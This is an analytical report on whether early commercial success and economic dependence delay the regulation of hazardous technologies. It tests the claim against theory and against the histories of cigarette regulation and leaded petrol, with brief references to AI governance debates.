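# Does early commercial success of a technology weaken later political will to regulate it?

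## The claim and how it could be tested

Governments usually regulate a hazardous technology after it is in wide use, sometimes decades after. One common explanation is the technology's commercial success. It earns money and gains users before anyone understands its risks. By the time evidence of harm appears, firms, workers, users, investors and governments rely on it, so politicians hesitate to restrict it. Historians and campaigners have given this explanation for cigarettes, leaded petrol, fossil fuels and social media. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because some plans would let the industry grow first and impose a pause or strict controls later.

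In this report, commercial success means wide paid use of a technology, measured by sales, users, investment or share of the economy. Economic dependence means the losses that firms, workers, users, investors and governments would bear if a government restricted the technology. The two usually rise together, but a product can sell in huge numbers and create little dependence if it has a good substitute, meaning an alternative that delivers most of the benefit without the harm. Political will means readiness to adopt and enforce binding rules. We can judge it by laws, votes, strictness and enforcement, but not by statements, because politicians can make them without acting on them. Regulatory lag is the number of years between credible evidence of harm and the first binding rule that reduces it.

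### A weak claim and a strong claim

In its weak form, the claim is that dependence delays or softens rules. In its strong form, dependence prevents them.

The strong claim would be false if even one country had imposed binding rules that substantially cut a technology's harm while still depending heavily on that technology. Dependence needs to be measured separately from the outcome, for example by jobs, tax receipts or the price of the best substitute. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss every counterexample by inferring from the rules themselves that dependence had already fallen, and no evidence could count against the claim.

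No single case can refute the weak claim, because a government that took ten years to regulate a giant industry might have regulated a small one in three. Refuting it would require comparing technologies with equally strong evidence of harm and equally good substitutes, and finding that how late and how strictly they were regulated was unrelated to the degree of dependence on them. There are few such matched sets in history, so the weak claim is hard to either refute or confirm.

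Existing evidence already counts against the strong claim as a general law. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that rich democracies had controlled a great many technological risks. Civil aviation is central to the economy, yet its rules are very strict and hardly anyone in politics opposes them, because everyone dreads a crash. With ordinary pollution, Parson writes, advocates of control often lose the first round or two and then win. Growth helps them because harm rises with output, which makes the case for control easier to argue. Long disputes over feasibility also give engineers time to reduce the cost of control. Commercial success can therefore strengthen or weaken political will, and a fair test has to look for both effects. Even the weak claim would still be a concern, because Parson warns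 that catching up late counts as success only where the damage is gradual and reversible.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known theory behind the claim comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its social harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen smog or lead in petrol. Seventy years later, everyone could see the problems, but the car was very hard to change.

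Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless but did not conclude the same about control, so he worked on the later half of the problem, which is how to keep a technology correctable. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. In practice this means keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, choosing low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown, and watching for errors long after launch. He also listed warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling report that he found these signs in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

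Collingridge admitted that keeping a technology correctable involves trade-offs, but the philosopher Marvin Croy thought Collingridge had no way to say when they were worth accepting. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, pointed out that a planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have budgeted for monitoring it. Deciding how much flexibility to build in therefore takes some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's more modest advice was to always include some correctable designs among those under development. He also denied that early ignorance is total, since people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908. Parson takes this further, observing that new machines often do harm through old, well-understood mechanisms, such as emissions of a known pollutant.

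Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), separate three assumptions within the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. If knowledge often comes earlier than Collingridge supposed, ignorance explains less of the delay in regulation, and power must explain more of it, meaning who can block a change and why.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, objects to how people use the dilemma. He reads it as implying that technologies should be controlled while they are young, and he complains that scholars who invoke it seldom say what the rules should be. He thinks this leads to premature regulation of harms that nobody has yet observed. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) does use the dilemma to defend early rules, specifically the European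 Union's AI Act, but it also describes harms that have already occurred. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), Thierer instead asked the US Congress for a temporary ban on certain new AI rules, so that small firms could grow and officials could find out which problems deserve regulation.

This objection seems partly right. Rules written without understanding a technology are likely to be poor, and poor rules can become entrenched too. But Thierer's proposal depends on political will surviving the waiting period, which is the point in dispute, and his own precedents don't show that it does. Congress banned certain internet taxes in 1998 and made the ban permanent in 2016. A 2004 law restraining federal regulators of commercial human spaceflight runs until 2028. Both measures may have lasted because they worked well, but neither is yet an example of a government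 that waited, learned and then regulated.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, seeks a middle course between the two positions. It proposes that governments avoid heavy rules for now but spend on expertise, reporting requirements and flexible legal powers, because such capacity takes years to build. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open. It addresses governments' ignorance and lack of legal powers, but does much less to help if the industry has meanwhile become so valuable that governments are unwilling to regulate it.

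### How success could weaken political will

Firms are the obvious place to start because they organise so easily, for reasons the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. This temptation grows with the size of the group, since a member who acts alone collects a tenth of the gain in a group of ten identical members but only a millionth in a group of a million (Olson, 2008, *collective action*).

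Suppose a rule would cost five firms $1 billion a year in total and spare 100 million people $20 worth of harm each. The public would gain twice what the firms lose. Yet each firm stands to lose $200 million and will pay for its own lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up a weekend to campaign for $20. A small group with much at stake in a rule, called a concentrated interest, therefore organises more easily than a large group whose members each gain or lose a little. Consistent with this, Olson noted that 153 of 421 US trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members, while only a minute fraction of consumers had joined the National Consumers' League.

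Olson's argument has limits that people often leave out when they borrow it. He expected single industries to win on issues specific to them, but saw no such advantage for business as a whole on broad national questions, because business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organising as any other. A single industry's advantage comes from its small numbers, so even three struggling firms can organise well. Commercial success adds a larger stake and more money to defend it.

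The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how the costs and benefits of a policy fall, and sorted regulatory politics into four types, which DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, sets out in a review of Wilson's book:

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

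Leaving a harmful product unregulated concentrates the benefits on its makers and spreads the costs thinly over everyone else, which Wilson called client politics. Regulating it concentrates the costs on the makers and spreads the benefits across the public, so somebody has to mobilize scattered supporters. Once most households own the product, the costs of regulation are spread widely too. The politics then become more majoritarian, and makers can point to millions of voters who would lose something. Wilson distrusted simple accounts in which industry always gets its way. He gave considerable weight to ideas, including what officials had learned at college a decade or two earlier.

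Legislators have a reason to protect industries that employ their constituents. In *Driving Support*, Moore compared roll-call votes in the US Congress with the number of car workers in each district and found that members respond to those workers as well as to campaign donations. In *Economic influence activities and the strategic location of investment*, de Figueiredo and Raiha argue that firms deliberately place jobs in the districts of the legislators who oversee them, and place more there as those legislators gain power.

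Users may resist regulation for reasons that have little to do with money. They have arranged their days around a product, and a rule aimed at their own behaviour can look like an attack on their liberty. Parson gives firearms as an example. Governments can also come to rely on tax or settlement income from a technology. This fiscal dependence gives the treasury a reason to object to rules that reduce sales.

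Early commercial success can also lead to lock-in, where past investment, habits and laws make a technology hard to replace even when a better one exists. Collingridge described how lock-in can reinforce itself in electricity supply. Planners forecast rising demand and build power stations as a precaution, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as forecast. Even without lobbying, a minister who cares a great deal about a harm may choose a slow phase-out because a fast one would leave homes without heat. One could say that the minister's will is intact and only acting has become harder. This can rarely be distinguished from weaker will by looking at laws and votes, and the delay is the same for the people exposed to the harm.

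### Rival explanations

A late rule does not by itself show that dependence on the technology caused the delay, because the evidence of harm may also have come late. Parson finds that nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century began with a newly discovered way of doing harm, and he regards this as a better predictor of delay than the newness of the technology. Measuring the delay from the arrival of credible evidence removes some of the problem, though people disagree about when evidence became credible. Late evidence is at best an incomplete explanation for leaded petrol, because Needleman and Gee record in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the danger in 1925.

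Another possibility is that industry shaped the science. A handful of experts can dominate a field and determine what dose is considered safe. Genus and Stirling call this the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken safety threshold. This explanation overlaps with the claim, since profits pay for research. But the mechanism differs because misled officials don't know there is a harm to weigh, while dependence on the technology holds back officials who do.

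Sometimes a technology goes unregulated because no agency has the legal authority to act. If that is the whole explanation, rules should follow soon after a legislature grants the authority, however large the industry has become. If the legislature keeps refusing to grant it, that refusal still needs an explanation.

Lawmakers may also oppose regulation on principle. In testimony to Congress, Thierer contrasts a "regulate-first" Europe with a "try-first" America. People who hold the second view would resist rules just as firmly for a small industry as for a large one. If principle explains the resistance, it should vary by party and country but change little as the industry grows.

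### The selection problem

Leaded petrol, tobacco and fossil fuels are the usual examples in discussions of this subject because governments regulated them late, which makes them poor evidence about what causes delay. Suppose 100 large industries and 100 small ones all turn out to be harmful, and governments are slow to act on 30 in each group. Size made no difference, but because people tend to write books about large-scale harm, almost all the famous slow cases will be large, and readers are likely to conclude that size causes delay. Collingridge's own material had some of this bias. According to Parson, he drew mainly on nuclear power and the big sources of air and water pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, along with the history of the car.

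Causation could also run the other way, because strict early rules may keep a technology small. A survey that found small industries under tight rules and large ones under loose rules could reflect the effect of regulation on growth, even if dependence on a technology had no effect on how strictly it was regulated.

The remedy is to include large industries that governments did regulate, and to look inside each case at the order of events. Three questions are worth putting to every one:

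- How large was dependence when credible evidence of harm arrived? The date matters, because an industry that was small at that moment and grew during the delay cannot owe the start of the delay to its size.
- Did officials cite dependence as a reason not to act? Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did so for AI in March 2025 when he said, in a remark that Thierer quotes, that "we don't want to overregulate that we destroy the AI industry". Such statements are useful but imperfect evidence. A politician may give the economy as a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds, and one who acts to please a donor will not mention it.
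- What had changed by the time rules came? If a cheap substitute had appeared or the industry had already shrunk, the case fits the claim. If dependence was as great as ever and the change was a disaster, a court ruling, a new law or a new government, the strong claim fails for that case, and the weak claim has to rest on how long the rules took and how strict they were.

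## Cigarettes, 1890s to 2026: early bans, mass use and slow regulation

American governments tried to regulate cigarettes twice, once before they were a mass product and once after. Fifteen US states banned them between 1893 and 1921, but none of the bans remained by 1927. When strong evidence of harm appeared in 1950, Americans were smoking more than 3,500 cigarettes per adult each year. Congress took another 59 years to give a health agency authority over cigarettes.

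### The first bans

Washington was the first state to ban cigarettes. Its 1893 act, *In Relation to Cigarettes*, made it a crime to make, buy, sell or give away cigarettes or cigarette paper, with a fine of up to $500. Most Americans who used tobacco at the time chewed it or smoked pipes or cigars. According to the historian Cassandra Tate, in *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*, the reformers behind the bans included temperance workers, religious leaders and teachers, who worried mainly that cigarettes led boys to drink, drugs and crime. A few makers of pipe tobacco and cigars joined them because they resented the competition.

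*Social Reformers and Regulation* (Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher, 2000) examines where the bans passed. No one took up the idea of a ban until there was an active reform movement. Bans then passed where they met little opposition, either because few constituents smoked or because the state had no cigarette industry jobs to lose. The weak claim predicts this pattern, which also fits Collingridge's view that a young technology is easy to control.

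The states' reasons for giving up their bans are less clear. One may be that cigarettes had become popular. Annual consumption per adult rose from 54 cigarettes in 1900 to 285 in 1915, 665 in 1920 and 1,085 in 1925, according to Infoplease's *Cigarette Consumption, United States, 1900-2011*. Boyd (2001), in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, a review of Tate's book *Cigarette Wars*, singles out the First World War as the event that broke the anti-cigarette campaign. Congress put cigarettes in soldiers' rations. The YMCA and the Salvation Army, which had campaigned against cigarettes, began handing them out, partly to keep the troops away from alcohol and prostitutes. After the war, veterans' groups told legislators that the bans were unpatriotic.

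The dates only partly support this. Indiana, Washington, Minnesota and Wisconsin repealed their bans between 1909 and 1915, before the United States entered the war and while consumption was still below one cigarette a day per adult. A court ruling ended Illinois's ban within six months. The war and mass smoking could plausibly explain repeal only in the eight states that still had bans just before the country entered the war in 1917. Idaho and Utah passed bans in 1921 and dropped them within two years.

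The other possible reason for repeal is tax revenue. Tate thinks the tobacco lobby mattered less than the states' need to replace the money they lost when national Prohibition ended legal alcohol sales. North Dakota, Iowa and Kansas all introduced cigarette taxes and licence fees as they legalised sales. In Iowa, Governor Nathan Kendall signed a tax of two cents a pack in April 1921. *Iowa Imposes First Cigarette Tax*, by Notes on Iowa, quotes him as saying that "so material a contribution to the treasury would be especially welcome".

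However, Kansas had banned alcohol in 1881 and North Dakota when it became a state in 1889, so neither had much legal alcohol revenue left to lose in 1920. They may simply have wanted the money from taxing cigarettes. The Kansas Historical Society says that merchants ignored the cigarette ban and charged high prices, so the state was forgoing tax on a trade that existed anyway (though *Anti Cigarette Law* (1927), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, described the ban as rigorously enforced). These states were not yet fiscally dependent on cigarettes, because they had no cigarette income to protect, but they could see that a popular product would yield some.

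Even badly enforced bans seem to have had an effect. *Early Cigarette Prohibition During War and Peace* (Fung, Hoehn-Velasco and Pesko, 2025) uses a 1950s survey of veterans that recorded when each man started smoking. It compares the change in the rate at which people took up smoking in states that repealed a ban (it counts sixteen states with bans rather than fifteen) with the change elsewhere over the same years. Repeal raised the rate of starting before age 20 or 25 by more than 13%.

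So popularity and revenue probably helped end the bans that survived until the war, but they don't explain the first four repeals well. The bans also rested mostly on moral objections. Campaigners correctly claimed that cigarettes caused heart disease and emphysema, but they had little evidence. We therefore can't learn from this episode how a government behaves once it knows that a popular product kills people.

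### From the cancer studies to the first rules

A 1928 study of 217 patients in Massachusetts linked smoking to cancer, and by 1940 researchers had published more than forty studies identifying cigarettes as a health risk. The medical profession was not convinced. As late as 1948 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* judged that the benefits of smoking outweighed the risks. In 1950 three large studies of smokers and non-smokers gave much stronger evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, so it is reasonable to measure the delay from that year.

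Dependence was already very large by then. Consumption was 3,522 cigarettes per adult a year in 1950. It peaked at 4,345 in 1963, according to *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. That is about twelve a day per adult, including non-smokers, and eighty times the figure for 1900. Tobacco farmers were also well organised. Under a federal programme that began in the 1930s, grower groups kept prices up by limiting the acreage under tobacco, according to a review of Sarah Milov's *The Cigarette* in the LSE Review of Books (2020).

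On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, concluded from some 7,000 articles that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The report's chapter on *Consumption of Tobacco Products in the United States* put the number of regular tobacco users at close to 70 million. Seven days after the report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, proposed compulsory warnings. Its final rule, in June 1964, required every pack and every advertisement to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

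That rule never took effect. The FTC postponed it at Congress's request, and in 1965 Congress passed its own law. The law required a milder warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous", and for several years it prevented anyone from requiring warnings in advertisements. Congress wrote in the law that it wanted to protect "commerce and the national economy" as far as it could while still informing consumers about the risk.

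| Step | Year | Years after the 1950 studies | Years after the 1964 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring warnings on packs | 1965 | 15 | 1 |
| End of cigarette advertising on television and radio | 1971 | 21 | 7 |
| Law giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco | 2009 | 59 | 45 |

If the 1928 study is treated as already credible, each figure in the third column rises by 22 years. A bigger difficulty is identifying the first rule that reduced harm. The 1965 label was binding but weak. After the advertising ban, consumption per adult rose slightly, from 3,985 cigarettes in 1970 to 4,123 in 1975. One likely reason is that the ban also ended most of the free antismoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run alongside the advertisements. The shortest defensible estimate of the lag is therefore 15 years, and the true figure may be well over 20.

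The events of 1964 and 1965 are good evidence for the weak claim. The FTC and Congress had the same science at almost the same time. The FTC, which did not answer to voters in tobacco districts, wrote the stricter rule, and Congress softened it, citing the economy.

### The Supreme Court and a "basic industry"

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had always said that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. In 1996 it reversed that position, deciding that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which brought them under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. It then issued rules to keep tobacco from children. The rules banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo ID checks for buyers younger than 27, confined vending machines to adult-only premises and reduced most print advertising to black text on white. Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers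 sued to overturn them.

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court sided with the companies by five votes to four (O'Connor Institute). The 1938 law requires the FDA to keep a product off the market unless there is reasonable assurance that it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco was unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if the law covered cigarettes, the agency would have to ban them. But the Court reasoned that Congress clearly meant cigarettes to stay on sale. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, none of which was a ban, and had rejected bills that would have given the FDA jurisdiction. A farming statute still in force called tobacco marketing "one of the greatest basic industries of the United States". The Court therefore concluded that the 1938 law could not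 cover tobacco.

The justices were interpreting what Congress intended, not weighing jobs against deaths, and Congress had written the industry's economic importance into law. The passage about basic industries comes from a 1938 act on crop prices, passed twelve years before the cancer studies. A statement made for farmers therefore helped to defeat a health rule 62 years later. This is lock-in through law, and it worked without any lobbying at the time of the decision.

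The Court also argued from the industry's size. It said Congress was unlikely to delegate a decision "of such economic and political magnitude" to an agency without being explicit. This reasoning makes an industry harder to regulate under an existing law once it has grown large outside the regulator's authority.

Users' dependence was also an argument against a ban. The FDA did not want one, and argued that it would be dangerous because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and many would turn to a black market. Anthony Celebrezze, the health secretary in 1964, had urged Congress not to give the FDA authority over smoking products because that might outlaw cigarettes, which he did not think the American people would accept after Prohibition. His concern was about tens of millions of smokers, and it would have mattered even if the manufacturers had been poor.

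A lack of legal authority, one of the rival explanations for late rules, did hold the FDA back. But Congress could have supplied that authority at any time and repeatedly declined. By the time it did so in 2009, consumption per adult had fallen to less than half its peak, and Congress had bought out the growers' price support programme five years earlier. A new president and Congress had also taken office, and Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported the bill. Since several things had changed, the case fits the weak claim but does not prove it. The 2009 law also forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright, so Congress kept some of its old protection for the industry.

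### Doubt about the science

Manufacturers also spent decades disputing the evidence. In January 1954 the main US companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying that the link with lung cancer was unproven and promising to pay for research. In 2006, a federal court ruled that Altria (the parent of Philip Morris), R.J. Reynolds and others had repeatedly broken racketeering law. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022) note in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* that the ruling listed 145 separate acts. Makers of leaded petrol had funded and steered research in a similar way.

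The 1964 report helps to separate the effect of doubt from that of dependence. Before it, officials who hesitated could honestly say that the question was open. Industry-sponsored doubt and ordinary scientific caution may explain much of the 14 years between the 1950 studies and the report, but they explain much less of the 45 years that followed. The Supreme Court noted that the health consequences of tobacco were well known when Congress passed its tobacco laws. *State Legislators' Attitudes and Voting Intentions toward Tobacco Control Legislation* (Goldstein, Cohen and colleagues, 1997) reports a 1994 survey of legislators in Texas, Vermont and North Carolina, the country's leading tobacco state. Most agreed that secondhand smoke can cause lung cancer and that smokers are addicted to nicotine.

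After 1964 the industry turned to raising doubts about newer questions, and we can sometimes measure the delay this caused. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris, with help from the congressman Thomas Bliley, used a strategy it called "sand in the gears" to hold up a federal risk assessment of second-hand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992. Secrecy probably slowed the FDA too, because its case for jurisdiction drew on the companies' own research and statements about nicotine, much of which outsiders could not see until the 1990s.

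The Bliley episode also shows why the separation can never be complete. Bliley represented Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had a large factory. The company's doubts about the science received attention partly because the jobs it provided had gained it an ally in Congress.

### Money and votes

If dependence works through concentrated interests, it should be visible in how legislators vote. Luke and Krauss (2004), in *Where there's smoke there's money*, compared the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco bills between 1997 and 2000 with the donations each member had received from tobacco companies' political action committees. US firms' employees and shareholders give to candidates through these committees. Among Republicans, each additional $10,000 was associated with a 3.5% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote. The link was stronger among Democrats, even though Republicans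 voted with the industry more than three times as often. State-level factors were also associated with votes.

Taken at face value, 3.5% for $10,000 is a small effect for Republicans, and the money may not have caused it. If a company gives only to members who already dislike tobacco taxes, its donations will correlate almost perfectly with pro-tobacco votes without changing any of them. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids published a comparison with this problem. When a committee of both houses killed a bill in 2004 to give the FDA authority over tobacco, the members who voted against it had received an average of $27,255 each from the tobacco industry's political committees since 1999, and those who voted for it had received $5,505. The comparison can't show whether the industry bought those votes or rewarded them.

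Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, tried to tell the two apart by controlling for each member's general attitude to business and regulation. Ideology then explained the industry's success in Congress better than donations or the votes of members from tobacco-growing areas did. The tobacco-state bloc was usually too weak to protect even the growers' own price supports, let alone decide votes on cigarette taxes.

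This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which a successful industry wins legislators' votes through jobs and donations. It favours a rival explanation, that many politicians oppose regulation on principle. But Wright's method has two limits. Researchers normally infer a member's ideology from other votes, and some of those votes may reflect years of support from business in general. Roll calls also don't show what happens before a bill reaches the floor. Bliley needed no majority to delay the risk assessment, and the 2004 bill failed in a small committee after a majority of the committee's senators had voted in favour.

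The timing of donations could help show whether they influence politicians, since a donation made before a change of mind is more suspicious than one made after it. But the industry also gives more when it feels threatened. *Price Isn't Everything* tracks tobacco donations to state politicians around 150 changes in state cigarette tax between 1989 and 2009, and finds that donations rose before a change. Donation totals alone might therefore make tobacco money look like a cause of tax increases. Nobody knows what Congress would have done without the donations. The safest reading is that they had a small effect, mostly on members who were not already committed.

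### Governments that live on tobacco income

The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 ended the lawsuits that most US states had brought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states an estimated $206 billion and accepted limits on advertising. As the CDC pointed out at the time, the agreement did not require the states to spend the money on preventing smoking. The payments also rise and fall with the number of packs the companies sell, so a state that cut smoking sharply would damage its own budget. In effect, the states had acquired a new cigarette tax, and several soon borrowed against the future income.

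In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond for an appeal. The company warned that it might not be able to make its next settlement payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years before, then asked the judge to accept a smaller bond, and he lowered it. They had reasons beyond their budgets, since bankruptcy might have left nobody to honour the settlement's advertising limits. Still, it seems unlikely that they would have intervened if the payments had not been at stake. They were protecting the company's solvency, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether they would have opposed a new health rule.

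A government that needs revenue from cigarettes has good reason to tax them heavily and to resist banning them. The CDC estimated in 1999 that a 10% increase in price reduces demand for cigarettes by about 4%. Suppose smokers buy 100 packs at $5 each, including $2 of tax. If the state adds 50 cents of tax, the price rises by 10% and sales fall to 96 packs, but revenue rises from $200 to $240. A ban that worked would cost the state the full $200. Iowa replaced its ban with a tax in 1921, with the support of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had spent years campaigning against cigarettes.

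In China, the extreme case, a state monopoly makes and sells nearly all cigarettes and also helps to regulate them. In 2023 it brought in about 1.5 trillion yuan in taxes and profits, roughly 7% of the government's general revenue. China joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2005, but it still has no national law against smoking in indoor public places and no picture warnings on packs. It did raise its tobacco tax in 2015, and sales fell, as one would expect from the arithmetic above. Thailand also has a state-owned cigarette maker, but in 2019 it became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging, so state ownership does not by itself prevent strict regulation. Thailand's treasury relies on tobacco too, but its health officials have long had strong influence of their own, and the monopoly does not regulate itself.

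### Generational bans

A generational ban forbids sales to anyone born after a fixed date, so the legal age of purchase rises by a year every year. New Zealand passed the first such national law in 2022, for people born on or after 1 January 2009. A new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before the ban took effect. Ministers said the ban would feed a black market. But Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, had also said the extra tobacco revenue, which she put at about a billion New Zealand dollars, would help pay for tax cuts.

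That is a direct statement of fiscal motive. The shrinking market did not protect the law, even though only about 7% of the country's adults smoked every day. The previous government had passed the law despite facing the same loss of revenue, but the new government needed the money more.

Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act received Royal Assent in April 2026 (Association of Directors of Public Health, 2026). From 1 January 2027, it will be an offence for shops anywhere in the United Kingdom to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS guide *What is the new law on tobacco*. The Treasury still collects several billion pounds a year in tobacco duty, so the law is a counterexample to the strong claim that fiscal dependence prevents regulation.

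By most other measures, Britain already depended little on cigarettes. Official estimates cited in Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10* show that 9.8% of British adults smoked in 2025. The country's last big cigarette factories closed in the 2010s, and vaping is a fairly good substitute for smoking. When Parliament acted, there were few smokers and few jobs at stake, much as Alston and colleagues found in the American states of 1900. The law also lets everyone who could already legally buy cigarettes continue to do so, because the oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it begins.

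Regulation helped bring about the fall in smoking that made further regulation easier. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 24.7% in 1997, and the CDC credits higher taxes, advertising limits, indoor smoking restrictions and public information, along with scientific evidence about smoking. In *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation*, DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim (2020) observe that regulation intensified over the previous two decades, when there were fewer smokers to object. Each rule that persuades some people to quit leaves fewer to oppose the next one. Governments that were too dependent on cigarettes to ban them in 1965 could still begin with labels and taxes, which reduced some of that dependence over the next sixty years. Smoking continued to kill people during those decades, including more than 400,000 a year in the United States by the 1990s.

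## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021: approved when new, removed when universal

Leaded petrol contains a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a poisonous liquid that stops engines from knocking. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the last country gave it up in 2021. Its history counts against the idea that governments lose the will to regulate a product as it succeeds. US officials let it stay on sale in 1926, about three years after sales began, when drivers could still manage without it. They began removing it in the 1970s, when about 90% of US petrol contained lead.

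### What the lead did

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air in a cylinder, then lights the mixture with a spark. Higher compression gets more power out of each gallon. But if the pressure is too high, part of the mixture explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly outward from the spark. The driver hears a metallic rattle, known as knock, and the engine loses power and may be damaged. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

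General Motors (GM) began looking for a cure for engine knock in 1916. On 9 December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol would prevent it. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), the laboratory had found a technically better additive, but a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead would treat a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley estimated that GM could capture 20% of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. The company named the product "Ethyl", leaving out the word "lead".

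### Warnings, deaths and local bans

Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded petrol was on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang in the air of busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official wanted the service to run its own experiments, but the director of the division that would have done the work objected that it might take a year, that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and that industry could supply the data. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley answered that the companies had thought about it very seriously but had no experimental data.

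Leaded petrol went on sale in a few markets on 1 February 1923. In August 1924 GM, its part-owner DuPont, and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now ExxonMobil) partnered to sell it through the Ethyl Corporation.

Making the concentrated additive was much more dangerous than burning it in diluted form. Seven workers at the Dayton and DuPont plants died between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, but nobody outside the companies connected the deaths. Then, in the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 workers in a unit at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and another 35 had tremors, palsies or hallucinations. Newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol, and New York City kept its ban for more than three years.

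The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines announced that its tests on animals had found little danger to the public from exhaust. GM had paid for the tests. Under the first contract, in September 1923, the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation won the right to approve them. Critics, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up, as it would in a street.

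### The conference of May 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health to Washington to discuss leaded petrol. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said civilisation depended on better motor fuels. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers. Their opponents replied that lead was a known cumulative poison, so the makers should have to prove their product was safe.

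The leading opponent was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. He had already made his best-known prediction in a speech to safety engineers on 21 April. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes him as saying that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Rosner and Markowitz give a longer version, in which he added that large numbers of cars would have been sold by then. He was describing the second half of the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book, and he was right, since nearly all American petrol contained lead by 1950.

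Not all of Henderson's warnings were so accurate. In October 1924 he had told reporters that one faulty car could cause poisoning and mania along Fifth Avenue. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* explains that Henderson at first believed the public would be exposed to pure tetraethyl lead, but the companies diluted it about a thousand to one. Officials therefore had some reason to doubt him in 1925.

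Most of the public health specialists at the conference did not support a permanent ban either. They thought it unfair to prohibit a useful product without strong evidence that it was hurting people. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a health commissioner stopping sales. But public suspicion was strong enough that the Ethyl Corporation suspended production and sales for more than nine months while a committee of university experts investigated.

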